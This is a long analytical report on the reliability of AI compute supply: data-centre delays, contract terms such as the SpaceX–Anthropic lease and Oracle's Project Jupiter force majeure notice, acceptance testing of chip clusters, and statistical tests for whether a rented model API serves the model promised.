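The two sides may have meant different milestones at Shackelford. Tom's Hardware describes the whole 1.4-gigawatt campus as due in late 2026, but Epoch AI's April report says that was the developer's date for handing over the first building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* cites a state filing that gives 15 February 2027 for that building, and it adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. If late 2026 means the end of December, the handover would be about six weeks late, well within SynMax's three-month limit, but OpenAI could not use the building until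 about August.

SynMax gains from publicity about delays because it sells the data behind these findings. Its article on the newspaper report asks readers to request a demonstration, and in June it followed up with *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), aimed at investors and suppliers. The estimate may still be right, since clients would presumably stop paying for forecasts that kept failing, but SynMax gives its full list of projects only to clients.

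The estimate may depend more on which projects are counted than on the images. SynMax says that nearly 600 projects were once said to be opening in 2026 and that about 200 were likely to do so. By that count two-thirds would miss 2026, so the 40% figure presumably refers to a shorter list. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a separate estimate by Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be delayed.

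Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that claims of this kind count speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. Their forecast for North American capacity at the end of the year had moved by about 1% in six months for the largest cloud companies' own sites, and by less than 5% for rented ones. They work for SemiAnalysis, which also sells data, and a stable forecast doesn't prove that the buildings opened. Still, a relying party whose provider has a site, equipment on order and a signed grid agreement should not assume a 40% chance of delay just because the average project has one.

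By December 2026 the public evidence on OpenAI's three Texas sites was mixed:

| Site | Earlier date | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Last six buildings due by mid-2026 | Four of the six delivered by 10 September; the other two estimated for November |
| Shackelford | First building handed over in late 2026 | State filing gives February 2027; estimated to work from August 2027 |
| Milam | First building delivered by October 2026 | Framing and roofing in a March image; delivery unconfirmed |

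Even Abilene, which was supposedly on track, seems to have finished months after mid-2026, although that date may have referred to the buildings, not to working chips. Milam is the hardest to judge. A March satellite image in Epoch AI's April report shows steel framing and roofing for the first building. There was still enough time then to deliver it by October, but the image can't show whether the work kept pace. Nobody can score the 40% estimate yet, because a project due in December will not be three months late until March.

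### The Abilene expansion that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI and Oracle had also discussed expanding Abilene from about 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the plan, and other outlets soon shortened this to "canceled". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that only the expansion had ended, and that the companies had never signed a lease for it. The original eight buildings went ahead, as did the companies' separate agreement for 4.5 gigawatts across several American sites.

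Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". It said two buildings were working and it had completed the leasing for the 4.5 gigawatts. Neither statement was about the expansion, so they could both be true without contradicting Bloomberg. OpenAI's head of compute, Sachin Katti, said the company had considered expanding Abilene further but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Oracle then added that the site's planned capacity was not delayed, which looks doubtful now that the last buildings have come after mid-2026.

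Reports attributed the decision to failed financing talks and to winter weather that had damaged confidence in the site by knocking out its liquid cooling for several days. The Information reported that the real reason was that power was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling its Rubin chips, due in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI would have been filling new buildings with older Blackwell chips.

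The argument about chips is plausible but incomplete, since OpenAI could presumably have asked for Rubin chips in the new buildings. It would have had to renegotiate the price and perhaps change the cooling and power equipment. Nor did the wait for power put off every customer. Microsoft later agreed to take the adjacent site, which Epoch AI puts at 900 megawatts. (Tom's Hardware gives 600 for the expansion. That could be IT power, because at Abilene's ratio it would mean about 860 megawatts in total.)

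A planner who had counted on OpenAI having 2 gigawatts at Abilene would have been too high by about 0.8 gigawatts. Satellite images could not have corrected the mistake, and they may make it worse in 2027, when they will show new buildings next to OpenAI's that belong to Microsoft's project. The planner would have needed to check whether OpenAI had signed the lease.

### What an outsider cannot see

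The Federation of American Scientists study shows how images can be used to check a company's claims about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its opening date also moved, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

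The study and Epoch AI's database are not fully independent sources, because the researcher who wrote the study had worked on the database. She acknowledges that ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building, not how many chips are inside or which model they are. Clouds block the view, some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans, and small data centres look like any other commercial building. For Colossus, the cooling method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the published figure of 300 but would be too wide for most plans.

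Heat can show whether a building is running. SynMax used thermal images from drones at Abilene, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution. But a warm building might be operating at half its capacity or running tests.

A camera also cannot show whether the network between the chips is fast enough to train a large model, or how often the machines fail. Abilene would have looked much the same from above during its winter outage as it did the week before. Only someone with access to the machines can test their network speed and failure rate.

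Images also don't show who gets to use the chips. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know which company uses a data centre, or how much of it, because rental agreements are often secret. The user at Abilene is known, but an OpenAI safety team still couldn't learn from photographs or permits how many of the campus's roughly 400,000 chips it would get.

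## Whether the contract gives the provider a reason to deliver

A finished data centre can serve any customer. When there isn't enough capacity for everyone, the contracts largely determine who gets it, and they also determine who pays if the building is late. A relying party should read its contract to find out what the provider would lose by failing to deliver, because a duty to deliver offers little protection if the provider would lose little by breaking it.

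### The clauses that decide who bears a failure

| Clause | What it does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay | Makes the buyer pay for capacity it doesn't use | Whether payment starts before delivery |
| Delivery deadline | Sets the date after which the provider is in breach | Whether the date is fixed or only an estimate |
| Delay damages | Set a sum the provider owes for each late day or week | The cap on the total |
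| Service credits | Take money off a later bill when machines fail | Whether they are the buyer's only remedy |
| Force majeure | Excuses or delays performance after events outside a party's control | Whether permits, power and chip shortages count |
| Termination | Lets a party leave | Whether the provider can leave when the buyer has done nothing wrong |
| Priority of allocation | Ranks customers in a shortage | Whether the provider's own projects come first |
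| Guarantee | Makes a parent company or bank pay if the provider doesn't | The maximum, the expiry date and what triggers payment |

One clause can cancel the effect of another. Suppose a provider owes $100,000 for each day it is late, up to $2 million. It reaches the cap after 20 days and owes nothing more for a further six months of delay. The contract therefore also needs a final date after which the buyer can end it and recover anything it paid in advance.

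A guarantee from a bank is usually stronger than one from a parent company. The bank can agree to pay as soon as the buyer demands it, whereas a parent may dispute the claim or be in the same financial trouble as its subsidiary. Under either guarantee, the buyer receives money rather than the promised chips.

A buyer can't assume that this year's contract resembles last year's. Rajat Rana, a lawyer who works on such deals, told Reuters in September 2026 that data-centre contracts were already "massively different" from those signed in January.

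### When diverting capacity pays

A provider gains by giving promised capacity to somebody else when the extra revenue exceeds the damages it would owe plus the future business it would lose.

Suppose a provider has rented out 10,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, and the market price then rises to $3. The buyer's contract caps damages at 10% of the fees under the contract. (All the figures are invented.)

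| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10,000 × 90 × 24 | 21.6 million |
| Contracted fees | 21.6 million × $2 | $43.2 million |
| Revenue if resold | 21.6 million × $3 | $64.8 million |
| Extra revenue | $64.8 million − $43.2 million | $21.6 million |
| Maximum damages | 10% of $43.2 million | $4.32 million |
| Gain before lost business | $21.6 million − $4.32 million | $17.28 million |

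With this cap, the provider gains by diverting the chips at any resale price above $2.20, unless it would lose enough future business to offset the gain. At a resale price of $3, the cap would have to be half the fees for damages alone to remove the gain.

Losing the buyer's future business can cost the provider more than paying damages. If the buyer would have kept the chips for another year, and the provider made a profit of 40 cents per chip-hour, the provider would give up about $35 million. But in a shortage another customer would soon take those chips, so the provider would lose much less. The buyer's threat to leave is therefore weakest during a shortage, which is also when the provider has the most to gain from diverting the capacity.

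The test leaves out some factors that could reduce the provider's gain from reselling the chips. The new customer has to want them for the same 90 days, and a judge may refuse to apply the cap if the provider broke the contract deliberately. But a provider may be able to divert capacity without an obvious breach, by supplying older machines or blaming a late delivery on force majeure. A buyer can ask for a clause requiring the provider to hand over any extra it earns from reselling reserved chips. That would remove the gain whatever the resale price, although the buyer would also need a right to inspect the usage records.

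A cap based on fees gives no protection to a government institute or university that receives free compute, because with no fees the cap is zero. An internal safety team is in a similar position.

### SpaceX's right to take its chips back

SpaceX rents Anthropic a large amount of compute through its SpaceXAI subsidiary. It will soon be able to end the arrangement without breaching the contract, so it would owe no damages.

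SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity was being added. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Headlines such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total for the full three years, though neither company was committed to the full term.

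Eight days later Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, publicly described the deal as a 180-day lease. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips itself, and promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). The 180 days consist of an initial three months followed by the 90-day notice period, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

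The companies enlarged the deal by October, and the right to leave survived:

| | June terms | October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |
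| Earliest end | about November 2026 | April or 1 May 2027 for one; 30 May to 29 June for the other |

The last row gives ranges because the public descriptions name only the months in which the locked periods end. This is also why sources differ on the earliest exits. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) puts them at the end of April and June, while *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts them at early April and the end of May.

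In late May the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it had not filed its agreements with Anthropic with its prospectus. SpaceX replied that it did not substantially depend on them, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" in the current shortage. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, but a customer applying the incentive test would want to know how easily the provider could replace it.

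SpaceX has other customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, another developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX* reports that Google's deal is for 110,000 Nvidia chips at about €800 million (roughly $920 million) a month. That is about $8,400 per chip a month, compared with about $3,800 for Anthropic's 325,000 chips under the June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, and Anthropic's price per chip may have risen since, but the gap is large enough that Anthropic can't assume SpaceX would lose money by replacing it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that SpaceX could give Anthropic notice and then charge two or three times as much.

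SpaceX would also be taking a risk. One customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified that customer as Anthropic. Finding new customers for so many chips at once could take months.

It is unclear which company is more likely to leave. In November an account on X posted that the deal would not continue past mid-2027, in what it called a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. Infobae notes that neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. A week later he said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic had not announced such an order.

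The fee depends partly on delivery. The Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic as putting the monthly cost at $3.1 billion "once all capacity has been delivered". Anthropic expected that to happen in December 2026, with different fees until then. This gives SpaceX a reason to finish on time that it would not have if Anthropic paid the full amount from the start.

Public evidence does not show that all the capacity arrived by December. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity across all its sites on 30 September and aimed for nearly 2.2 by the end of October, but by 24 November it had not confirmed reaching that target. If Bloomberg is right about the customer, Anthropic paid SpaceX an average of about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. That is more than the June rate and just over half the October rate, which is consistent with partial delivery. But the average doesn't show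 how many chips were running, because the companies have not disclosed the fees for the months before full delivery.

Once the locked periods end, an Anthropic team using these chips can be sure of them for only the next 90 days. A five-month safety test on SpaceX's machines would have to be able to move elsewhere partway through.

### Project Jupiter and the missing gas

In September 2026 Oracle used a force majeure clause to protect itself from a delay at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus it plans to run for OpenAI. Oracle is the main tenant, and the developer is STACK Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment company Blue Owl.

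The campus needs 2.45 gigawatts, which Oracle plans to get from natural-gas fuel cells. The gas has to come through a new 17-mile pipeline. The pipeline's target date had slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). New Mexico had refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, and the fuel-cell plant lacked an air-quality permit.

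Oracle's notice to the Blue Owl unit became public on 24 September. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that the notice was meant to let Oracle delay some payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening, not to let it leave the deal. Public reports don't specify which payments Oracle could delay or for how long. Blue Owl would bear part of the cost, because it has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns a lower return until construction ends.

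The public statements were more optimistic than the notice. Oracle said that the project "remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments. But a person familiar with the deal told Reuters that the project was running a year late. Oracle might have sent the notice as a precaution, since many contracts let a party claim force majeure only if it gives notice promptly. That would make Oracle's statement easier to believe, but the project would still need gas.

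The power supply has become less certain since then:

- On 14 October an environmental group asked the state to dismiss the permit application, after updated modelling had doubled the expected concentrations of pollutants.
- On 15 October Oracle announced a new design that would cut the plant's yearly greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).
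- On 22 October lawyers for the state's environment department wrote that such late revisions meant the application was "not ready for primetime".
- On 3 November the department and the developers of the power plant asked to cancel the permit hearing due on 7 December. The department could not estimate how long its review would take.

The last two come from KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), which also reports that Deb Haaland, the incoming governor, plans to pause large data-centre projects on her first day in office. The data-centre buildings were nearly complete by October, but nobody had started building the power plant. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) describes the plant's site as empty apart from a truck carrying eight sample tanks. Oracle estimates that the plant will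 need 7,000 fuel cells.

The redesign could matter if Oracle and Blue Owl dispute the notice. A state's refusal to allow a pipeline probably counts as outside Oracle's control, but Oracle chose to change the plant's design during the review, so Blue Owl could argue that Oracle caused some of the delay. Oracle could answer that it made the change because of the regulator's questions. The outcome would depend on the wording of the contract, which neither company has published.

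The notice concerns payments between Oracle and Blue Owl. A valid claim would move some of the cost of the delay from one to the other, but it would not get OpenAI its compute. OpenAI would have to check its own contract with Oracle to see whether the same delay excuses Oracle there too.

### "Best reasonable efforts" and the AstraZeneca vaccine

A provider can also fall far short while arguing that it has kept its promise, as AstraZeneca did with the European Union in 2021.

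In August 2020, the European Commission agreed to buy 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The schedule called for a total of 120 million doses by the end of March 2021 and 300 million by the end of June, but these were estimates, and AstraZeneca promised only to use its "best reasonable efforts" to meet them. The contract defined these efforts as, roughly, those a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses by the end of March and about 100 million by the end of June.

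Production problems at a plant in Belgium caused much of the early shortfall, but AstraZeneca's plants in Britain were working and supplying Britain. Pascal Soriot, the chief executive, said that Britain had reached its agreement three months before the EU and had secured first claim on the vaccine made in Britain. The Commission replied that its contract counted British plants among those that could supply the EU. AstraZeneca had also warranted that it had no other obligations that would interfere with the EU order.

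Britain's own contract also used the phrase "best reasonable efforts", so Britain more likely did better because of its earlier claim on the British plants. The incentive test doesn't explain the outcome either, at least if it counts only money, because AstraZeneca had promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic. A buyer that checked only whether someone else would pay more would have missed the danger.

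Governments could also override the contracts. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses that AstraZeneca was sending to Australia.

The Commission sued in April, asking a Brussels court to order AstraZeneca to deliver 120 million doses by the end of June and all 300 million by the end of September. On 18 June the court ordered the company to deliver a total of 80.2 million by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. It found that AstraZeneca should have used the British plants for the EU as well, but that the EU had no right to priority over the company's other customers.

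Both sides claimed to have won. The €10 penalty was more than five times the €1.78 price per dose that a Belgian minister had published by mistake, which would normally be a strong incentive. But AstraZeneca said it had already delivered more than 70 million doses, so the order required little that it wasn't about to do anyway. The two sides settled that September, and AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, nine months after the original date, with capped rebates for late doses.

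### Why damages don't replace a resource needed by a date

Even a complete court victory in June would have come too late for people who needed vaccines in March. A buyer of computing time has the same problem if it needs the chips before a launch and a court rules afterward.

The buyer of the 10,000 chips keeps the $43.2 million it would have paid and receives $4.32 million in damages. Together, at $3 per chip-hour, these sums pay for about 7,300 chips for 90 days. With no cap on damages, the buyer might recover the full $21.6 million price difference and could afford all 10,000. But it would need another provider with 10,000 suitable chips available on the same day, and it would probably have to pay for them long before it received any damages.

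The buyer also loses more than the price of the chips. Many contracts exclude compensation for lost profits, so the buyer may bear the full cost of a delayed launch. If it launches on time with less safety testing, some of the harm could fall on users and other people who have no contract with the provider.

A right to replacement chips from the provider's other sites is more useful to the buyer than a larger payment, as long as those sites are not full too. A duty to warn the buyer as soon as a delay looks likely is also more useful than a larger payment, if the warning comes while the buyer still has time to find other machines or change the launch date.

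### Whether the provider can pay, and whether it has sold the capacity twice

Contract terms matter less if the provider runs out of money. Anthropic warns investors that some suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it their capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the company's compute and other commitments either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, facilities or permits, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that was due by September 2027, so most of this capacity probably won't arrive in time to replace SpaceX's if SpaceX leaves in the spring.

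A relying party can start with the provider's published accounts. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in the quarter it reported in September 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was minus $5 billion. A large company can borrow to cover such a gap for some time. A small one may need a new loan for every site, so its customers should ask whether the lender has already released the money for their site, and whether the lender could seize the chips if the provider missed a payment. They should also check which company signed the contract. If it was a subsidiary with few assets, the parent's wealth matters only if the parent gave a guarantee.

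Trouble at one provider can also make borrowing harder for others. Reuters reported that Oracle's notice was affecting talks about financing other data centres, including one that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio. A developer that has spread its orders across several providers could therefore still see several of them fail at once if they all rely on the same lenders and those lenders become cautious.

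A buyer can check whether a provider has sold the same capacity twice by adding up what the provider has promised all its customers and comparing the total with what it has. SpaceX's public figures allow a rough check. If Anthropic pays the same price per chip as it did in June, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 chips. Google's 110,000 bring the total to 916,000. At 2 kilowatts each, roughly the power per chip at Abilene, they would need about 1.8 gigawatts, slightly more than SpaceX had in September.

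This means that SpaceX may have needed new capacity to serve both customers in full, even before counting Reflection AI or SpaceX's own model, Grok. It isn't evidence of double-selling, because SpaceX had not yet promised full delivery in September, Anthropic may be paying more per chip now, and SpaceX says it has enough capacity for its customers and its own models. A provider that sells capacity before building it can keep all its promises if construction goes well, but otherwise will have to choose which customers to serve.

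A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for better evidence than this. The provider could list the halls and machines it has reserved for the buyer, promise that nobody else has a claim on them, and let an auditor compare the list with its other contracts. The auditor can keep the other customers' names secret and still report whether the provider has reserved more machines than it has. AstraZeneca's warranty covered only the promise that nobody else had a claim, and the EU had no comparable way to test it before the doses were late.

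## Whether delivered compute works as promised

If a buyer pays only for the machines it accepts, as Anthropic does under its contract with Nscale, its protection depends on how good the acceptance test is. A company that rents a model instead of machines may not know which model it is getting. Buyers therefore have to measure what they get, and they can start before delivery.

### Two checks before delivery

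Before awarding a contract, the US government can send staff to judge whether the company is able to do the work. This pre-award survey typically includes a site visit, according to AcqNotes' *Proposal Development*. The survey team fills in the relevant parts of six forms listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013): a general form and one each on technical ability, production, quality assurance, finances and accounting.

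One of the standards behind the survey, under the current interim rules, *FAR Overhaul*, is that a contractor must be able to meet the schedule "taking into consideration all existing commercial and governmental business commitments". This standard suits compute particularly well. Applying it to a cloud company means checking whether the company has sold the same capacity to more than one customer.

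But the survey measures what a company should be able to do, not what it has done. A company can satisfy the rules with evidence that it could obtain equipment and staff it doesn't have yet. The company also generally vouches for its subcontractors, although the government may check them directly. The survey helps only if the buyer is willing to turn the company down. Federal inspectors found failing quality systems at Emergent's vaccine plant, for example, but the government signed the contract a month later.

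The survey may also be dropped. The interim rules from August 2025 leave its section empty. The permanent rules still contained it in January 2026, and Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes the formal rulemaking as under way. Officials must still decide whether a contractor is capable, and they can ask its customers, suppliers and banks, so much of the check could continue without the survey.

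Carmakers go further and make a supplier's factory run at the speed it has promised, in a trial called a run at rate. Under General Motors' *Run at Rate (GP-9)* (2008), the trial normally lasts a full production day, and never less than four hours. The factory must show that it can meet the combined demand of all its customers, including other carmakers. TE (2023), which makes electrical connectors, asks its suppliers to produce 125% of its peak demand, using the equipment and operators that will do the real work.

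Only good parts count toward the target in *Run at Rate* (Shinde, 2026). In its example, a production line should make one part a minute for eight hours, or 480 parts, but it stops for 45 minutes and scraps 12 parts. It therefore makes 423 good parts, or 88.1% of the target, and would fail if the buyer had set the pass mark at 95%.

The supplier knows the trial date well in advance, and under both companies' procedures it may be allowed to supervise the trial. General Motors normally accepts a letter as proof that the subcontractors can keep up. Such a letter would have done little to help Boeing with the 787. A one-day trial is also too short to reveal some faults, such as tools wearing out.

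Halls in a data centre often share power and cooling, so a cluster that runs perfectly while the neighbouring halls are empty may overheat once they fill up. A buyer of compute should ask for a test with the whole site under load, or retest the cluster after the other customers have moved in.

### Accepting a chip cluster

Acceptance starts with an inventory, in which the buyer records the model, memory and serial number of every chip and compares the list with its order. In a rented cluster, though, the provider may control the software that reports these details, and that software can misreport them.

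Hardware attestation makes it harder for a provider to fake what it has delivered. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement identifying itself and the protected software it is running. The buyer checks the signature with the manufacturer. The buyer also sends each chip a fresh random number to include in the statement, so that the provider can't replay an old one. If the buyer queries all the chips at once, the provider can't count one chip twice.

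Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can run work in a protected mode that supports such checks. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this mode reduced the output of a single H100 serving a small language model by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. With attestation, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. Attestation doesn't show how fast the chips run or whether the buyer will still have access to them later.

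The buyer then runs every chip at full load for hours or days to expose weak memory, poor cooling and unstable power. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips where hardware failure rates were high at first. Its engineers screened out slow and faulty machines before training. They also excluded machines that had failed before, because these were more likely to fail again even after repair. A buyer should therefore ask for each machine's repair history, and for a replacement when a machine fails the stress test.

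Testing the machines one by one does not test the network between them. During training the chips constantly exchange results, and they usually all wait for the slowest. Suppose 1,024 chips sit in 128 servers, the chips spend a fifth of each training step exchanging results, and one server's connection drops to half speed. The exchange takes twice as long, so every step takes 20% longer and the cluster does the work of about 853 chips. The average connection speed falls by only 0.4%, so the buyer has to check the slowest connection, first between pairs of servers and then with all of them busy at once.

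The network test shouldn't be too short either. *MCCL* (2026) cites research that found slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, and a five-minute test could easily fall between two of them.

After this, the buyer can run a standard benchmark, such as MLPerf Training, which measures how long a cluster takes to train a particular model to a set quality. The buyer can then compare the result with published ones for the same kind and number of chips. A poor result shows that something is wrong, but a good one is less informative because the provider can tune its machines for a public benchmark and a large cluster may finish it within minutes.

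The last and most useful test is a long run of the buyer's own work, using its software and data. It can reveal problems that the earlier tests miss. *Mycroft* (2025) describes "gray failures", in which training stops without an obvious alert and chips sit idle until somebody notices. The buyer can also switch off a machine to see how long the provider takes to replace it.

### Useful training time

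The long run lets the buyer estimate useful training time for planning. This is the share of paid time in which the job makes progress that it keeps, at the speed the provider promised. It excludes time spent waiting for repairs and time spent on work lost since the job last saved its progress. Hours when the job runs slower than promised count in part.

Suppose a buyer rents 1,024 chips for 30 days, or 720 hours. The job stops 15 times and loses an hour and a half to waiting and repeated work each time, for a total of 22.5 hours. For another 48 hours, a bad connection makes every step take 20% longer, which wastes 8 hours. That leaves 689.5 useful hours, or 96% of the rental period.

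A bigger job stops more often because a fault in any chip can stop the whole job. With 16 times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, the job would stop about eight times a day. If each stop took an hour and a half, only about half the paid time would be useful. Large clusters therefore need much faster recovery, and a buyer can't assume that a large cluster will have the same percentage of useful time as a small one.

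Published figures are hard to compare because teams measure different things. The BlueLM team claims 99% effective training uptime. *SIGMA* (2025), which covers clusters of 1,688 to 2,144 newly introduced chips, reports that allocated chips were busy more than 99% of the time between March and August 2025, but a chip also counts as busy while it repeats lost work. Users of that system also kept backup capacity, and a buyer who pays for 100 spare chips alongside 2,000 working ones can use at most about 95% of the chips it pays for at any time.

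*SIGMA* also reports that the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March to 80 in July. The longest run is a poor guide to a typical one, because a job that runs all month and fails once a day on average has about a two-in-three chance of going 80 hours without a failure at least once. The share of hardware failures from which jobs recovered automatically rose from 43% to 98% over five months, which is probably the more important improvement.

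*AIReSim* (2026) attributes a much lower figure to OpenAI, an average utilisation of 32–36% while training GPT-4. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 gave no hardware details, so the number probably comes from a leak. It probably measures how fast the chips ran as a share of their top speed, rather than the share of time they were in use, so even a cluster that was busy 99% of the time could have a figure this low. A contract that promises "95% utilisation" has to define which measure it uses.

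### How long the test has to run

The number of failures in a short test depends heavily on luck. To judge a result, the buyer needs a normal failure rate to compare it with, and one of the few public ones comes from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. A training job on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 2,100 chip-days or so. (A chip-day is one chip running for one day. *AIReSim* gives 466 failures for the same period, but that total includes 47 planned interruptions.)

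Newer work still uses a rate similar to this older one. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes, or once per 2,083 chip-days. That estimate may well come from the same Llama 3 data, so it only weakly confirms the rate. Failure rates given without a number of chips, such as *Mycroft*'s figure of one or more failures a day for ByteDance, are not useful here.

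Suppose a buyer tests 1,024 chips for three days, or 3,072 chip-days. At the Llama 3 rate it should expect about 1.46 interruptions. If failures are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

- e^(−1.46) ≈ 0.23, or 23%

A three-day run without a failure therefore proves little. Even a cluster somewhat worse than Meta's could manage it by luck. For 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than Meta's, the test has to be long enough that a cluster with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly. This takes about 6,300 chip-days:

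| Chips | Test length with no interruptions | Test length with one interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 25 days | 39 days |
| 1,024 | 6.2 days | 9.8 days |
| 4,096 | 1.5 days | 2.4 days |
| 16,384 | 9 hours | 15 hours |

Small buyers have it worst, because a cluster of 256 chips takes almost a month to show what a large one shows overnight.

A provider could reasonably refuse this test, because a cluster as reliable as Meta's would fail it 95% of the time, and one that broke down half as often would still fail it 78% of the time. A fairer test would count interruptions over the first 30 days of real use, with the customer paying a reduced fee until the count is in. At the Llama 3 rate, 1,024 chips would have about 15 interruptions in 30 days. If the contract allows up to 20, a cluster at that rate would pass about 93% of the time, and one interrupted twice as often would pass about 5% of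 the time.

These calculations are only a guide, because real failures aren't independent. *AIReSim* notes that failures tend to recur on the same servers, so one bad machine could use up most of the allowance. The contract should let the provider replace that machine and restart the count. New hardware may also fail more often in its first weeks. The buyer can't use the manufacturer's figures instead, because *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that real failure rates are substantially higher than vendors specify.

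### Whether a rented model is the one promised

Many researchers and companies rent a model through a provider's online interface, or API, and see only the text it returns. The provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy of the right one, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so needs less memory. It may also switch models temporarily when the right one is overloaded. A safety team that unknowingly tested a substitute would report results for the wrong model.

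Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family but not their size or whether they were quantized. A hidden instruction from the provider could often make them claim to be something else.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare outputs statistically instead. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to the API and to a reference copy of the model. It then measures how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. The test uses three averages:

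- A = similarity between two reference answers
- B = similarity between two API answers
- C = similarity between a reference answer and an API answer
- Difference = A + B − 2C

If both sets of answers come from the same model, C should be about the same as A and B, so the difference should be close to zero. Suppose A and B are both 12 matching positions. If C is also 12, the difference is 0, and if C is 9, the difference is 6. To check whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference that large, the auditor flags the API.

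Gao and colleagues tried this on five models, using 25 prompts made from Wikipedia snippets. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing full precision from 16-bit, the mildest change they tried. It detected swaps to an unrelated model nearly always, and swaps between closely related Llama models about three-quarters of the time.

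The researchers then audited 31 commercial APIs that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's APIs failed, and their sample answers were less varied than the original model's. Different settings or software could also change the answers, so the results don't prove that any company used a cheaper model. All of Together AI's APIs passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

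Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same kind of test. On smaller models, it caught 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the provider's answers came from the quantized copy, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Gao's 77.4% is a median that includes cruder changes, which explains part of the gap. It may not explain all of it, since Gao and colleagues also found that the test detected 8-bit copies well.

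Quantization was also hard to detect with other methods. Software trained to recognise a model's style can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. Benchmark scores barely differed either, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scoring 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its 8-bit copy scoring 77.8%. A buyer might reasonably not care about a difference this small, unless the buyer is testing the model's safety, which quantization could affect without changing the scores.

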